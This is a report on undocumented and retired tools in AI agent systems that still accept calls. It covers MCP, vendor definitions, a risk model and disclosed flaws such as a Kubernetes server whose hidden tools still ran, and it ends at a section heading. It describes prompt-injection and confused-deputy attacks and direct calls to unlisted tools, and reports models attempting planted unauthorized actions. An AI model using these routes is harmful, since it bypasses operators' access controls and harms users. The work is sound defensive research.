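# Shadow and zombie operations in AI agent systems: undocumented and dormant tools that still accept calls

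## What shadow and zombie operations are

A shadow operation is an action that software will perform on request even though it does not appear in any record held by the system's defenders. A zombie operation is one that software will still perform even though nobody has called it for some time or its owner has declared it retired. Both terms come from web service security, where they describe forgotten interfaces between programs. They now apply to AI agents too, because an agent acts by sending requests to other software, which may accept requests that nobody has documented.

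### Operations, specifications and agents

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. A shop's API might accept one request that looks up an order and another that cancels it. Each is an operation, which is a single action that software carries out on request. On the web, an operation has an address, called the endpoint, and a method that specifies the action, so reading an order and deleting it are two operations even when they share an address. An AI agent's operations are mostly tools, which are functions with names like `get_weather`, but another agent that accepts tasks is also an operation.

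A specification is any record the defender holds of which operations ought to exist, such as an OpenAPI file (a standard machine-readable description of a web API), a list of tools that a security team has approved, or an entry in a company's registry. Software can run without one. Nordic APIs' *What's The Difference Between Shadow APIs and Zombie APIs?* says that documentation is good practice but that an API can work without it. People therefore have to keep the record consistent with the running software, and the two diverge whenever someone changes one without updating the other. Because the record has to be one the defender holds, a tool that a bank installs without entering it in any list of its own is a shadow operation for the bank's defenders, even if the tool's maker describes it fully on a public website.

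An AI agent is a language model inside a loop. Surrounding software gives the model a goal, carries out the actions the model selects, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the same model without tools, which suggests a list of steps and guesses at what is really happening while the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand.

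Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits at more than 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. (Download counts include automated reinstallations, so they say more about activity than about the number of users.)

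The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model and faces the user; the MCP documentation gives the coding assistant Claude Code as an example. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server, and the servers provide the tools. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only the context it needs. A tool call gives the server a tool name, some arguments and any accompanying credentials, which is little basis for judging whether the request fits what the user wanted.

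*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes local and remote servers. The host starts a local server on the user's own machine, where it acts with that user's identity and files and can't be reached from remote networks. A remote server runs as a web service, and if it is on a commodity cloud platform, it is open to anyone on the internet unless its developer adds access controls.

### One tool call, step by step

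The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how an agent uses a tool, for example to answer a user's question about the weather in New York. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, with a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema for each. The schema formally specifies the inputs the tool expects. The host passes this list to the model, which picks `get_weather` and fills in the city. The client then sends a `tools/call` request with that name and those arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the temperature, which the client passes to the model.

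The protocol calls this arrangement "model-controlled" because the model can discover and invoke tools without a person choosing them. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any call. The host application displays the confirmation prompt, so a program that connects directly to the server bypasses it.

The two requests are older than the revision of 28 July 2026, but that revision changed much around them. It remains current until the next one, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated by the maintainers on 16 November, schedules for 30 March 2027. The Model Context Protocol draft keeps the same rules on listing, calling and access control. Before the July revision, every connection opened with a handshake, in which the two sides exchanged versions and capabilities and began a session. Padilla's account, based on measurements made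 in July 2026, still describes this handshake. The July revision removed both the handshake and the session, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, including, over HTTP, a header with the tool's name that a gateway can read.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another. They may still vary with the caller's credentials, so an administrator can receive a longer list than a guest. Each list now comes with a lifetime during which the client may reuse it without requesting it again. In the standard's example, the lifetime is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes.

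Callers can request hidden and withdrawn tools because a `tools/call` request contains a name but no proof of where the caller got it. A client with a four-minute-old list may in good faith call a tool that the server has since dropped from it. Someone else may send a name from an old manual. The server should return an "Unknown tool" error if its code no longer recognises the name, but if the function is still there, it will run unless something blocks the call.

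Call-time authorization, which checks whether a caller may run an operation just before it runs, should prevent this. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the design to the developer. It does not separately require a server to compare the requested tool name with the list it would have shown the caller. That comparison looks feasible because the list may vary with the caller's credentials, which arrive with every request, but not with the connection. Some servers have omitted the comparison and run tools that they had hidden.

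Knowing a tool's name should not entitle anyone to use it. The standard comes closest to stating this principle in its advice on handles, the reference strings that a server issues for things like a shopping basket. It warns that "a handle is a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's authorization on every call. That advice is non-binding and covers only handles, but the same reasoning applies to tool names.

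### Five sets and thirteen tools

Five facts about an operation settle whether it is a shadow, a zombie, both or neither:

- **Documented (D):** it appears in a specification the defender holds.
- **Listed (L):** the server shows it to the agent in answer to `tools/list`.
- **Callable (C):** the server will run it when a request names it.
- **Called (U):** someone has called it during a stated observation period, here the last 90 days.
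- **Retired (R):** its owner has declared it deprecated, archived or withdrawn.

Shadow operations are C ∖ D, the callable operations that are not documented. Dormant operations are C ∖ U, those that are callable but were not called during the period. Retired operations that still run are C ∩ R. A zombie operation is dormant, retired but still callable, or both, so anyone making a claim about zombies needs to say which they mean. Unlisted operations are C ∖ L, those the server will run but does not show.

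A hypothetical server has twelve callable tools, numbered 1 to 12. Its documentation covers tools 1 to 9 and a tool 13 that no longer exists. The agent's list shows tools 1 to 8. In the last 90 days, callers have used tools 1 to 6 and tool 10. The owner has retired tools 6 and 9.

| Tools | Documented | Listed | Callable | Called in 90 days | Retired | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | in order |
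| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | zombie (retired, still in use) |
| 7, 8 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | zombie (dormant) |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | zombie (dormant and retired) |
| 10 | no | no | yes | yes | no | shadow |
| 11, 12 | no | no | yes | no | no | shadow and zombie (dormant) |
| 13 | yes | no | no | no | no | dead entry |

Operations 10, 11 and 12 are shadow operations. Operations 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 are dormant, and of these only 9 is also retired.

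A defender has to compare the documentation with the server's tools by name, because comparing totals can undercount the undocumented ones. Here the documentation has ten entries and the server has twelve tools, a difference of two. But three tools are undocumented, since one of the ten entries is for tool 13, which isn't on the server.

Tool 10 is undocumented but busy, so a defender who switches it off will break someone's work. Switching off tool 6 will do the same, because callers kept using it after its owner withdrew it. The difficulty with tools 11 and 12 is finding them, because they appear in no documentation, tool list or recent traffic. A defender has to inspect the server's code or configuration, or try calling them.

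Tool 9 shows that "unlisted" and "shadow" are different properties, because the agent never sees the tool but the defender has it on record. The reverse can also happen, although the example contains no such case. If a server's owner adds a tool after the defender has approved the list, the agent sees the tool at once, but the defender's copy of the list does not include it. This can happen without any fault in the protocol, because MCP lets a server change its tools over time.

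These categories are less clear-cut than they look in the table. If "called in the last 90 days" is the test, an operation that runs only to close the books each December will look dormant for most of the year. Whether an operation is listed can depend on the client's credentials. The Model Context Protocol roadmap also includes work on "progressive discovery", an experimental arrangement in which clients would learn of tools as they need them instead of receiving the whole catalogue at the start. Whether a tool counts as listed would then also depend on how much of the catalogue the client had explored.

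A retired operation that still accepts calls is not always a sign of neglect. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated three features, roots, sampling and logging, and the protocol's maintainers promised to keep them working for at least twelve months. Users of a retired feature need time to move. This kind of overlap is normal as long as someone sets an end date and then removes the feature.

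### What other people mean by "zombie"

Other sources use "zombie" to mean quite different things. Applying each definition to the thirteen tools shows how much the definitions differ.

*Shadow, Orphan, Zombie API*, from the API security vendor Wallarm, defines zombies as deprecated APIs that everyone assumes are off but that are still in use. By that definition, the only zombie in the example is tool 6, which is retired but still has traffic. Wallarm's product uses a different test, which can pick out different tools. It looks for an endpoint that was in the previous version of the specification, is absent from the current version, and still shows up in traffic. Tool 6 fails that test because it is still documented, while tool 10 might pass if an earlier version of the documentation included it.

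Anne McCormick, a cloud architect at Cisco, explains that APIClarity, Cisco's tool for monitoring API traffic, uses "zombie" for a deprecated API that an application still accepts, whether or not anyone is using it. Tools 6 and 9 fit this definition. McCormick demonstrates detection on Sock Shop, a sample web store, by marking one catalogue endpoint as deprecated in the OpenAPI file and uploading the file to APIClarity, which then reports any call to that endpoint as a zombie. Because APIClarity reports a zombie only when it is called, tool 9 would remain unnoticed until someone used it. McCormick adds that removing the deprecated mark makes the endpoint legitimate again. This requires no change to the server, since the status depends on the file.

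The networking company F5 takes the idle sense. In F5's *Shadow APIs and zombie APIs*, a zombie is an endpoint that has received no traffic for an extended period, a period the definition leaves open. With 90 days as the period, the zombies are tools 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. (A product that learns of endpoints by watching traffic, as F5's does for shadow APIs, would know about 11 and 12 only if someone had called them at some earlier date.)

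F5's definition of a zombie requires that the operation receive no traffic, while Wallarm's requires that it receive some, so no operation can meet both definitions over the same period. If one vendor reports five zombies and the other reports one, both figures can be correct, because the vendors are counting different things.

Other writers' definitions fall somewhere in between. Nordic APIs counts APIs that are "deprecated or abandoned" but still usable. *Shadow, Rogue, and Zombie APIs* (Kin Lane, 2026) describes an API that both its team and its users have abandoned but nobody has deleted. In the example, tool 9 fits this description best. It seems wiser not to rely on the word "zombie" when reading any statistic, and to check whether the count covers dormant operations, retired ones, or retired ones still in use.

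Wallarm calls documented APIs without traffic "orphans". In the example, these are tools 7, 8, 9 and 13. Tools 7, 8 and 9 are also zombies by F5's definition. Tool 13 differs because it cannot run at all, but traffic data alone cannot distinguish it from the other three, which can. Wallarm also warns that an API may appear to have no traffic because requests reach it by a route that the monitoring does not cover.

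Wallarm mentions deleting an obsolete orphan from the specification as one possible response, to save effort on security checks. For tool 13, this is routine cleanup. But if tool 7 is deleted from the specification and its function is left on the server, it becomes a shadow operation. It still runs, but the defender no longer has a record of it.

"Shadow" is defined more consistently, though sources still differ. Wallarm and F5 both define it mainly by missing documentation, but Wallarm adds a lack of authorization or oversight, and F5 includes endpoints that are merely unmanaged. Wallarm's test also requires an endpoint to appear in live traffic, so it would find only tool 10 among the three shadow operations in the example. Lane uses "shadow" for APIs that slipped through undocumented and "rogue" for those that someone deliberately deployed outside the approved process. Wallarm uses "rogue"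 for shadow, orphan and zombie APIs collectively.

### Where the terms come from

People used the terms "shadow" and "zombie" for web APIs well before agents could call tools through MCP. In an IBM article, Reed (2023) described a zombie API as an abandoned, forgotten or outdated API. The article also reported a Salt Labs survey in which 54% of respondents named outdated or zombie APIs as their top concern. Salt Labs belongs to a company that sells API security, and the figure measures respondents' concern rather than the number of zombie APIs.

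The standard reference for the underlying problem is the API Security Top 10, a list of the main risks of insecure APIs and ways to reduce them. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on application security. The first edition, published at the end of 2019, included a category for improper management of API assets. It presented a proper inventory as a way to mitigate deprecated API versions and exposed debug endpoints, and a course description from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeats both problems. A deprecated version that still runs is a zombie in the sense of a retired operation that still accepts calls, while a debug endpoint that a developer left open and never recorded is a shadow.

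The second edition, of June 2023, renamed the category *Improper Inventory Management* (API9:2023). The entry's central idea is the "documentation blindspot". An API has one if the purpose of a host (a machine or address that serves the API) is unclear and nobody can say explicitly whether it is running in production or only for testing, whether the public, just partners or only staff should be able to reach it, and which version it is. According to the entry, running several versions of an API at once also expands the attack surface, meaning everything in a system that an attacker can reach and try to misuse.

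A Japanese translation, *API9:2023 不適切なインベントリ管理 (Improper Inventory Management)*, reports that OWASP rates the category as easy to exploit, widespread, of average difficulty to detect, and moderate in technical impact. These are grades on a coarse scale, so "widespread" should not be read as a measured frequency. The translation also explains that an old version can matter as much as a new one because both may connect to the same database, which holds real data.

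API9:2023 covers more than shadow and zombie operations. It also covers data that an organisation shares with outside parties without good reason, which can happen through an operation that everyone knows about. In a commentary on the entry, Wallarm calls it more a problem of process than a technical vulnerability. Lane similarly argues that every shadow, rogue and zombie API is a symptom of one failure, the lack of an authoritative registry.

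Lane's diagnosis is close to true by definition for shadows, since a complete registry leaves nothing undocumented. It is less convincing for zombies, because tools 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the example are all on record but are still dormant or retired. Lane's remedy is therefore broader than the diagnosis. Under it, each registry entry should have an owner, a lifecycle status and a defined end of life, and no API should run in production without them.

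Applying the terms to agents instead of web APIs adds a distinction between the tools that are documented and the tools that are listed. Programmers generally learn what an ordinary web API offers by reading its documentation, so there is little practical difference between the two. An MCP server generates a list of tools on request for a model to read, and that list can differ from both the defender's documentation and what the server will actually run. The older literature covers the difference between listed and callable tools far less, though it can leave a tool hidden from the agent but available to anyone who knows its name.

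### Two unrelated uses

The phrase "shadow API" has a second meaning in research on language models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it for third-party services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in regions where the official provider does not sell. To meet their criteria, a reseller must use its own credentials and not document the route to the model. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, and when they tested 24 endpoints to see whether each ran the advertised model, 45.83% failed. Their study concerns which model answers a request. The buyer knows the endpoint exists and may have it on record, so it need not be a shadow operation in this report's sense.

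"Shadow operations" can also refer to AI agents that employees use without approval. Zhang and colleagues, discussing earlier work by Puthal and colleagues, use the related term "shadow AI" for unsanctioned AI use inside organisations. An unapproved agent primarily calls operations, and it becomes a shadow operation itself only if other software can call it and no specification includes it. Even an agent that has passed every review may still be connected to a server that will run tools 10, 11 and 12.

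## The argument that unlisted and idle operations add risk

A server that will run unrecorded tools does harm only if several things happen in turn. Someone has to make a harmful call, the server has to accept it, and nobody must notice in time to stop it. For one operation over one year, the argument comes down to a product:

> expected harm = P(reached) × P(accepted) × P(unnoticed) × damage

An operation is reached when a person or an agent, deliberately or by mistake, sends it a call its owner would not want. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the steps need not be independent. The product leaves out any harm from calls that someone catches in time, which is a simplification.

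### What changes when an operation is undocumented or idle

Missing documentation mostly raises the two middle factors. A security team reviews the operations it has on record, so perhaps nobody has ever asked who should be able to call tool 10 in the earlier example, and the tool may accept calls that a reviewer would have blocked. Monitoring starts from the same record, so tool 10's traffic may go unexamined even though the tool is busy. Damage can also rise if an unreviewed tool has broader database rights than it needs. But the chance that anyone reaches the tool may well fall, because fewer people know about it.

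Idle operations add risk because people neglect them. An owner may stop patching an idle operation, so a flaw that lets callers bypass the access check stays open even after the newer version has a fix. If the operation has no owner, nobody receives alerts about it or has the authority to switch it off, so any damage continues for longer. Agents can end up in this state too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has terminated the supervisor that assigned their work.

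A dormant operation also has no normal traffic to compare a suspicious call with, which makes the call easy to notice but hard to judge. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) advises defenders to define baseline behaviour for each agent and to raise an alert on unexpected changes. For a tool with no calls in 90 days, the baseline is zero, so a single call stands out. But the defender has no way to tell whether the caller is a thief or the accountant who uses the tool every December. The alert also depends on someone monitoring the tool, which is unlikely for tools 11 and 12 because they are undocumented as well as dormant.

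The factors can offset one another, as these invented figures show:

| Operation | Reached | Accepted | Unnoticed | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented, in daily use | 10% | 5% | 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Undocumented, dormant | 2% | 50% | 80% | $1,000,000 | $8,000 |

The hidden tool is five times less likely to receive a harmful call, yet its expected harm is eight times higher. It also provides less benefit. Regular use may justify some risk, but a tool that nobody calls has little benefit to outweigh even a small expected loss, unless someone is keeping it for emergencies.

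### How an agent comes by a tool name

A conventional program calls the endpoints its programmer wrote into it, while an agent's model writes a tool name for each call. That name can come from an outdated list, an old manual, an earlier message in the conversation or the model's training data, or it can be a guess.

A model's guess at a tool name can succeed because developers tend to choose similar names. The tianpan.co blog post *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* gives the example of a project tracker, which very probably has a tool called something like `create_issue`. A model that has seen enough public servers in training can produce that name without seeing it in a list, and if the server has the tool, the call runs. The post's argument is based on how the protocol works, and it does not document an incident.

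Experiments provide evidence that models have such habits. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 300 requests without a tool list and sampled ten answers to each. The most common tool name for a request accounted for 61% to 78% of the answers on average, depending on the model. They also renamed the correct tool in a list, for example from `translateAmharic` to `lang_convert_amh`, without changing its description. Four recent strong models chose wrongly in 3.9% to 8.6% of cases with the original names and in 19.6% to 31.4% after the renaming.

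Those error rates include both calls to tools that do not exist and calls to real tools that were wrong for the job, so they overstate how often a model calls something off the list. Still, given these errors, if an owner renames a tool and leaves the old function running, some calls could keep arriving under the old name, and they would work. The same kind of error could lead an agent to install a retired server it remembers from training.

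*ToolRLA* (2026) reports that the rate of invented tool calls fell from about 8% to under 1% after its developers listed the valid names in every prompt, trained the model to recover from such errors, and checked each name against a registry before running anything. A registry check blocks calls to invented names, but it would still allow calls to a retired tool that remained in the registry.

Some agent software already makes this kind of check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. LangGraph and LlamaIndex check the tool name the model chose against the tools they hold. If the name is missing, LlamaIndex sends the model a "not found" message but raises no security alert. This lookup makes it hard for an agent to reach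 an unlisted tool, but the agent can still call a dormant tool on its list. An attacker who connects directly to the server bypasses the lookup.

### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero", as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo says in a ReversingLabs article. An outsider who cannot connect to a company's server may therefore still reach its tools by writing to someone whose agent can connect.

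Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sandbox test of 27 models in which the planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These figures count attempts, so they are relevant to how likely a call is to reach an operation, but they don't measure whether the server would accept it.

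An idle tool on the agent's list can contribute to harm without being called, because the model reads its description. CrowdStrike describes an attack in which a metrics tool's description contains an instruction to copy emailed reports to an outsider. The agent then adds the outsider's address when it uses a separate, properly reviewed email tool. A dormant tool is open to the same attack if someone can still edit its description.

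Whether a server accepts a call depends on whose permission it checks, and agents usually act with standing credentials of their own. This can create a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the person making a request and uses it to do what that person could not. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example from the computer scientist Norm Hardy. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write a statistics file in a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to a billing file in that directory. The compiler did so and destroyed the billing data.

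*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a version in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. If R is the set of permitted user-resource pairs, then (employee, HR database) ∉ R but (agent, HR database) ∈ R, because the agent needs the database for administrative work. When the agent runs the query, the employee gets data they could not have retrieved directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes language models as especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train them to question a user's authority.

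Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system must check whether the right person authorized the particular action, not only whether the agent holds a credential. Hidden tools seem likely to lack that check, because a developer may have assumed that only trusted software would know their names.

### How combinations grow

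Adding tools to an agent also adds combinations of tools. A set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 tools form 190 pairs. Adding five idle tools increases the number of tools by 25%, to 25, and the number of pairs by 58%, to 300.

Most of those pairs are harmless. A pair is risky when one tool reads outside text and the other acts, because instructions planted in the text can lead the agent to misuse the second tool. If 4 of the 20 tools read outside text and 3 others can send or delete things, there are 4 × 3 = 12 risky pairs. Adding the five idle tools doubles that to 6 × 4 = 24 if they include two more readers and one more tool that can send or delete, but leaves it at 12 if all five are calculators.

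Tools can also interact through shared files. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) discusses skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend an agent. In its example, a debugging skill uploads recent files from a directory to a public clipboard service, on the assumption that the directory contains only diagnostic files. This is harmless until another skill saves private data in that directory, and a reviewer who examines one skill at a time will miss the problem.

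*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such pairs are in ClawHub, a public registry of skills. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed inspection on their own, forming 211,575 pairs. A deliberately over-inclusive automated scan flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. After human review of a sample of 200 flagged cases, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the flags were real risks, or about 4% of all pairs under a further assumption. At that rate, the 110 pairs created by five idle tools would include four or five real risks, though pairs of tools chosen for one job may not resemble random pairs from a registry.

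The same study also gives a reason not to overstate the risk from pairs of skills. In a control test that kept a harmful request fixed and varied the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed. Extra tools widen what an agent could do, but whether it carries out a harmful request depends heavily on the model.

Errors in access rules also accumulate. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) points out that one wrong policy can let data leak, however many others are right. If each tool's policy has an independent 2% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 33% for 20 tools and 40% for 25. To keep the chance at 33% with 25 tools, the developers would have to cut the error rate per policy to 1.6%. Idle tools that share a single policy add less risk, because the risk depends on the number of independent decisions.

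### OWASP's entry on excessive functionality

OWASP treats unneeded tools as a design fault in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its Top 10 for applications built on language models, which is separate from its list for APIs. The entry covers damaging actions that result from a model's unexpected or manipulated output. It lists invented content and prompt injection as common triggers, and attributes the damage to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

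OWASP gives an example of excessive functionality in which developers tried a plugin, dropped it for a better one, and left it available to the agent. In this report's terms, the plugin is a dormant operation and arguably a retired one. Because it is still available to the agent, the model can call it without having to guess its name.

In another case from the entry, an assistant summarises a user's email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer chose a plugin that can also send them, and nobody removed the sending function. A malicious email then causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

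OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August and moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. The security vendor Akamai writes that the category still covers functionality, permissions and autonomy. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote of practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, and incident data from 7,714 records, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, determined the rest. Since the category also includes agents that misuse tools they need, its rank does not show how often a leftover tool was the cause.

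Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking in the ReversingLabs article, arguing that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument gives some reason to keep tools that an agent uses, but very little reason to keep a plugin that was tried and rejected.

### Three objections

A sceptic could rightly object that documentation is not a control, since an entry in an OpenAPI file does not stop an attacker. In a test Mellafe Zuvic ran with a mocked payment system, LangChain executed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, using a tool the developer had deliberately provided. All three products in the audit limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy.

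Documentation helps only when people or software act on it. A team can review, patch and monitor the tools it knows about. ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built for the study, refuses any tool missing from the operator's policy, so the record determines what runs in that system. A lack of documentation is therefore better seen as a sign that checks are probably missing than as a cause of harm in itself.

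A stronger objection is that an idle operation with sound call-time authorization adds little risk beyond possible flaws in its code. In the invented example, cutting the chance of acceptance from 50% to 1% lowers the hidden tool's expected harm from $8,000 to $160, well below the $1,000 for the documented one. The objection seems largely right, but sound authorization requires more than checking the agent's credential, which will not stop a confused deputy. The check also has to stay correct as staff change roles and the data behind the tool changes, while nobody is using the tool who would notice a fault.

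Even a correct check may not prevent every misuse. In their Akamai article *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias note that a server that supports old protocol versions may let a caller reach legacy code with weaker validation by declaring an old version. They add that a series of permitted calls can achieve something that no single call would allow. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

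Another fair objection is that a published tool list helps attackers. Zavodchik and colleagues call it "a searchable catalog of your attack surface". If a description warns agents not to use a tool for admin records, an attacker learns where those records are and may suspect that only the agent's cooperation protects them. Leaving a tool off the list does make it harder to reach.

But that protection is weak where the server has no call-time check, since one leaked or guessed name defeats it. The 2026 OWASP text, as quoted by Invicti, tells designers to assume that "hidden context is discoverable", which Invicti says includes tool schemas. An attacker can also ask a language model for likely names, and the habits that Qi and colleagues measured suggest that some of its guesses will be right. The objection also concerns the list that callers see, and a defender's own record can be complete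 without being public. A bank can keep every tool on file, show each caller only the tools they may use, and refuse calls to the rest.

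## Disclosed flaws in hidden, retired and dormant components

A server can hide a tool from a caller and still run it when that caller requests it. Security researchers have found this fault in several products that agents use, and related faults in retired and default components. Most of their reports have a number in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws and a severity score out of 10.

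### Hidden tools that still ran

The clearest case is CVE-2026-46519, a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, an open-source MCP server that lets an agent inspect and change a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on a cluster, or group of machines. An operator could restrict the agent with any of three settings. One left only the tools that read information, another removed the destructive tools, and the third allowed only the tools the operator listed.

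Operators had good reason to believe that these settings blocked everything else. According to a version of the project's README from before the fix, available as Glama's *MCP Server Kubernetes*, non-destructive mode "disables all destructive operations". The README listed six disabled tools, including `kubectl_delete`, which deletes resources, and `kubectl_generic`, which runs any Kubernetes command. A diagram in the same file showed a tool filter between the server and the code that carried out requests.

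The filter ran only when a client asked for the tool list. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, the code that handled calls looked up the requested name and ran the tool without checking the settings. In tests on a live cluster, each of the three settings removed `kubectl_delete` from the list, but a direct call still deleted a test pod (a small unit of running software). The advisory describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic" and credits Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security with finding the flaw.

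The server could also require a token to connect, but the token did not limit which tools the caller could use. A client that the operator had limited to reading could authenticate and delete things.

The CVE Program's *mcp-server-kubernetes Affected By Tool Access Control Bypass* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8, but the damage depended on the server's Kubernetes account. If that account had full administrative rights, which the advisory calls common in development and staging environments, any client that could reach the server could take over the cluster. The bypass could not give the server more rights than its account already had (Pignati, *CVE-2026-46519*, 2026), so an operator who had also given the server a read-only account would have been much less exposed.

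Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw by applying the same filter at the start of every call and returning an error for any tool outside the allowed set. CISA's assessment of 11 June 2026, in the CVE record, notes a proof of concept but no active exploitation. Pignati put the package's downloads at more than 20,000 a week. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) lists every release before 3.6.0 as affected, but its range starts at zero, and the oldest releases may have had no restrictions to bypass.

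The README named the destructive tools, so an attacker did not have to guess their names. They were unlisted operations, and whether they were also shadow operations depends on which record the operator kept. If the only record was a list of allowed tools with the single entry `kubectl_get`, every other tool on the server was a shadow operation. If the operator had kept the README, the tools were on record as disabled, and an inventory check would have found nothing wrong unless someone had tried calling a disabled tool.

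The same check is missing in CVE-2026-49291, but the tools involved are not hidden. The flaw affects mcp-memory-service, which stores notes that agents can retrieve in later conversations. An operator could give a client a read-only access token, and the service's ordinary web interface enforced that restriction by requiring write permission to store or delete a memory. The MCP endpoint required only read permission for every request, according to the CVE Program's *mcp-memory-service* (2026), and passed tool calls straight to their handlers, so a read-only client could store and delete memories. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* adds that the endpoint did not forward the user's identity with the call, so the code that ran the tool could not check the user's permissions.

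The memory service kept its read and write tools in the same registry behind the same access check, and nothing in the reports suggests that it hid any of them. The check was the wrong one for half of what it protected, so even a complete inventory of the tools would not have removed the flaw. The Kubernetes server, by contrast, had relied on leaving a tool off the list instead of checking access.

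The memory flaw scores 8.1. Its rating differs from the Kubernetes flaw's only in assigning no loss of confidentiality, presumably because a read-only client could already read the memories. The score may understate how much a false memory can affect an agent. Corgea's *mcp-memory-service*, a copy of the advisory, warns that the flaw could "influence future agent context", meaning a client without write permission could plant text for an agent to read later. The advisory suggested checking permission for each tool at call time and testing that the server rejects forbidden calls before they reach storage. Version 10.65.3 patches the flaw, and CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 22 June 2026.

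A check at call time can be incomplete. A different project with a similar name, mcp-kubernetes-server, had settings to disable writing and deleting. Before running a command, it checked only the first word, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025), so it could approve a command that began by reading and went on to delete something.

### An undocumented interface in the Comet browser

Comet is a browser with a built-in AI agent from the company Perplexity. In November 2025 the browser security company SquareX reported in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that an MCP interface let Comet's own embedded extensions run any command on the user's computer without the user's explicit permission. Mainstream browsers do not let extensions run local commands.

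SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) reports that the API had some official documentation, but it was limited and covered only the feature's intended purpose. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that users could not see or disable the extensions involved. The API was therefore a shadow operation for a company whose staff used Comet, though presumably not for Perplexity.

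SquareX demonstrated the danger with a malicious extension that impersonated Comet's analytics extension and ran ransomware. SquareX said that users were not asked to consent to each command and that nothing reliably verified who was behind the request. It also warned that anyone who broke into Perplexity's website could reach every Comet user's device.

Perplexity rejected the report, calling it "entirely false" and part of a growing problem of "fake security research", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser* reports SquareX's reply that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after the demonstration and that Comet now produced a message that local MCP was not enabled. SquareX also said that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack and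 that Perplexity had never answered its disclosure. The TechPlugged article adds that Perplexity describes the functions as under the user's control.

If SquareX's account of the update is right, there was something to switch off, so the report can hardly have been entirely false. The severity of the flaw is less clear. Lionel Litty, chief security architect at Menlo Security, says in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the demonstrated attack "requires clearing a significant bar", because the attacker has to persuade the user to turn on developer mode and install a malicious extension. An attacker who breached Perplexity could instead go through its website without the user's help. SquareX's researchers said they had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface. This case is weaker evidence than the two MCP servers, because Perplexity disputes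 it and most of the technical detail comes from SquareX, which sells protection against such attacks.

### A retired transport that missed a security check

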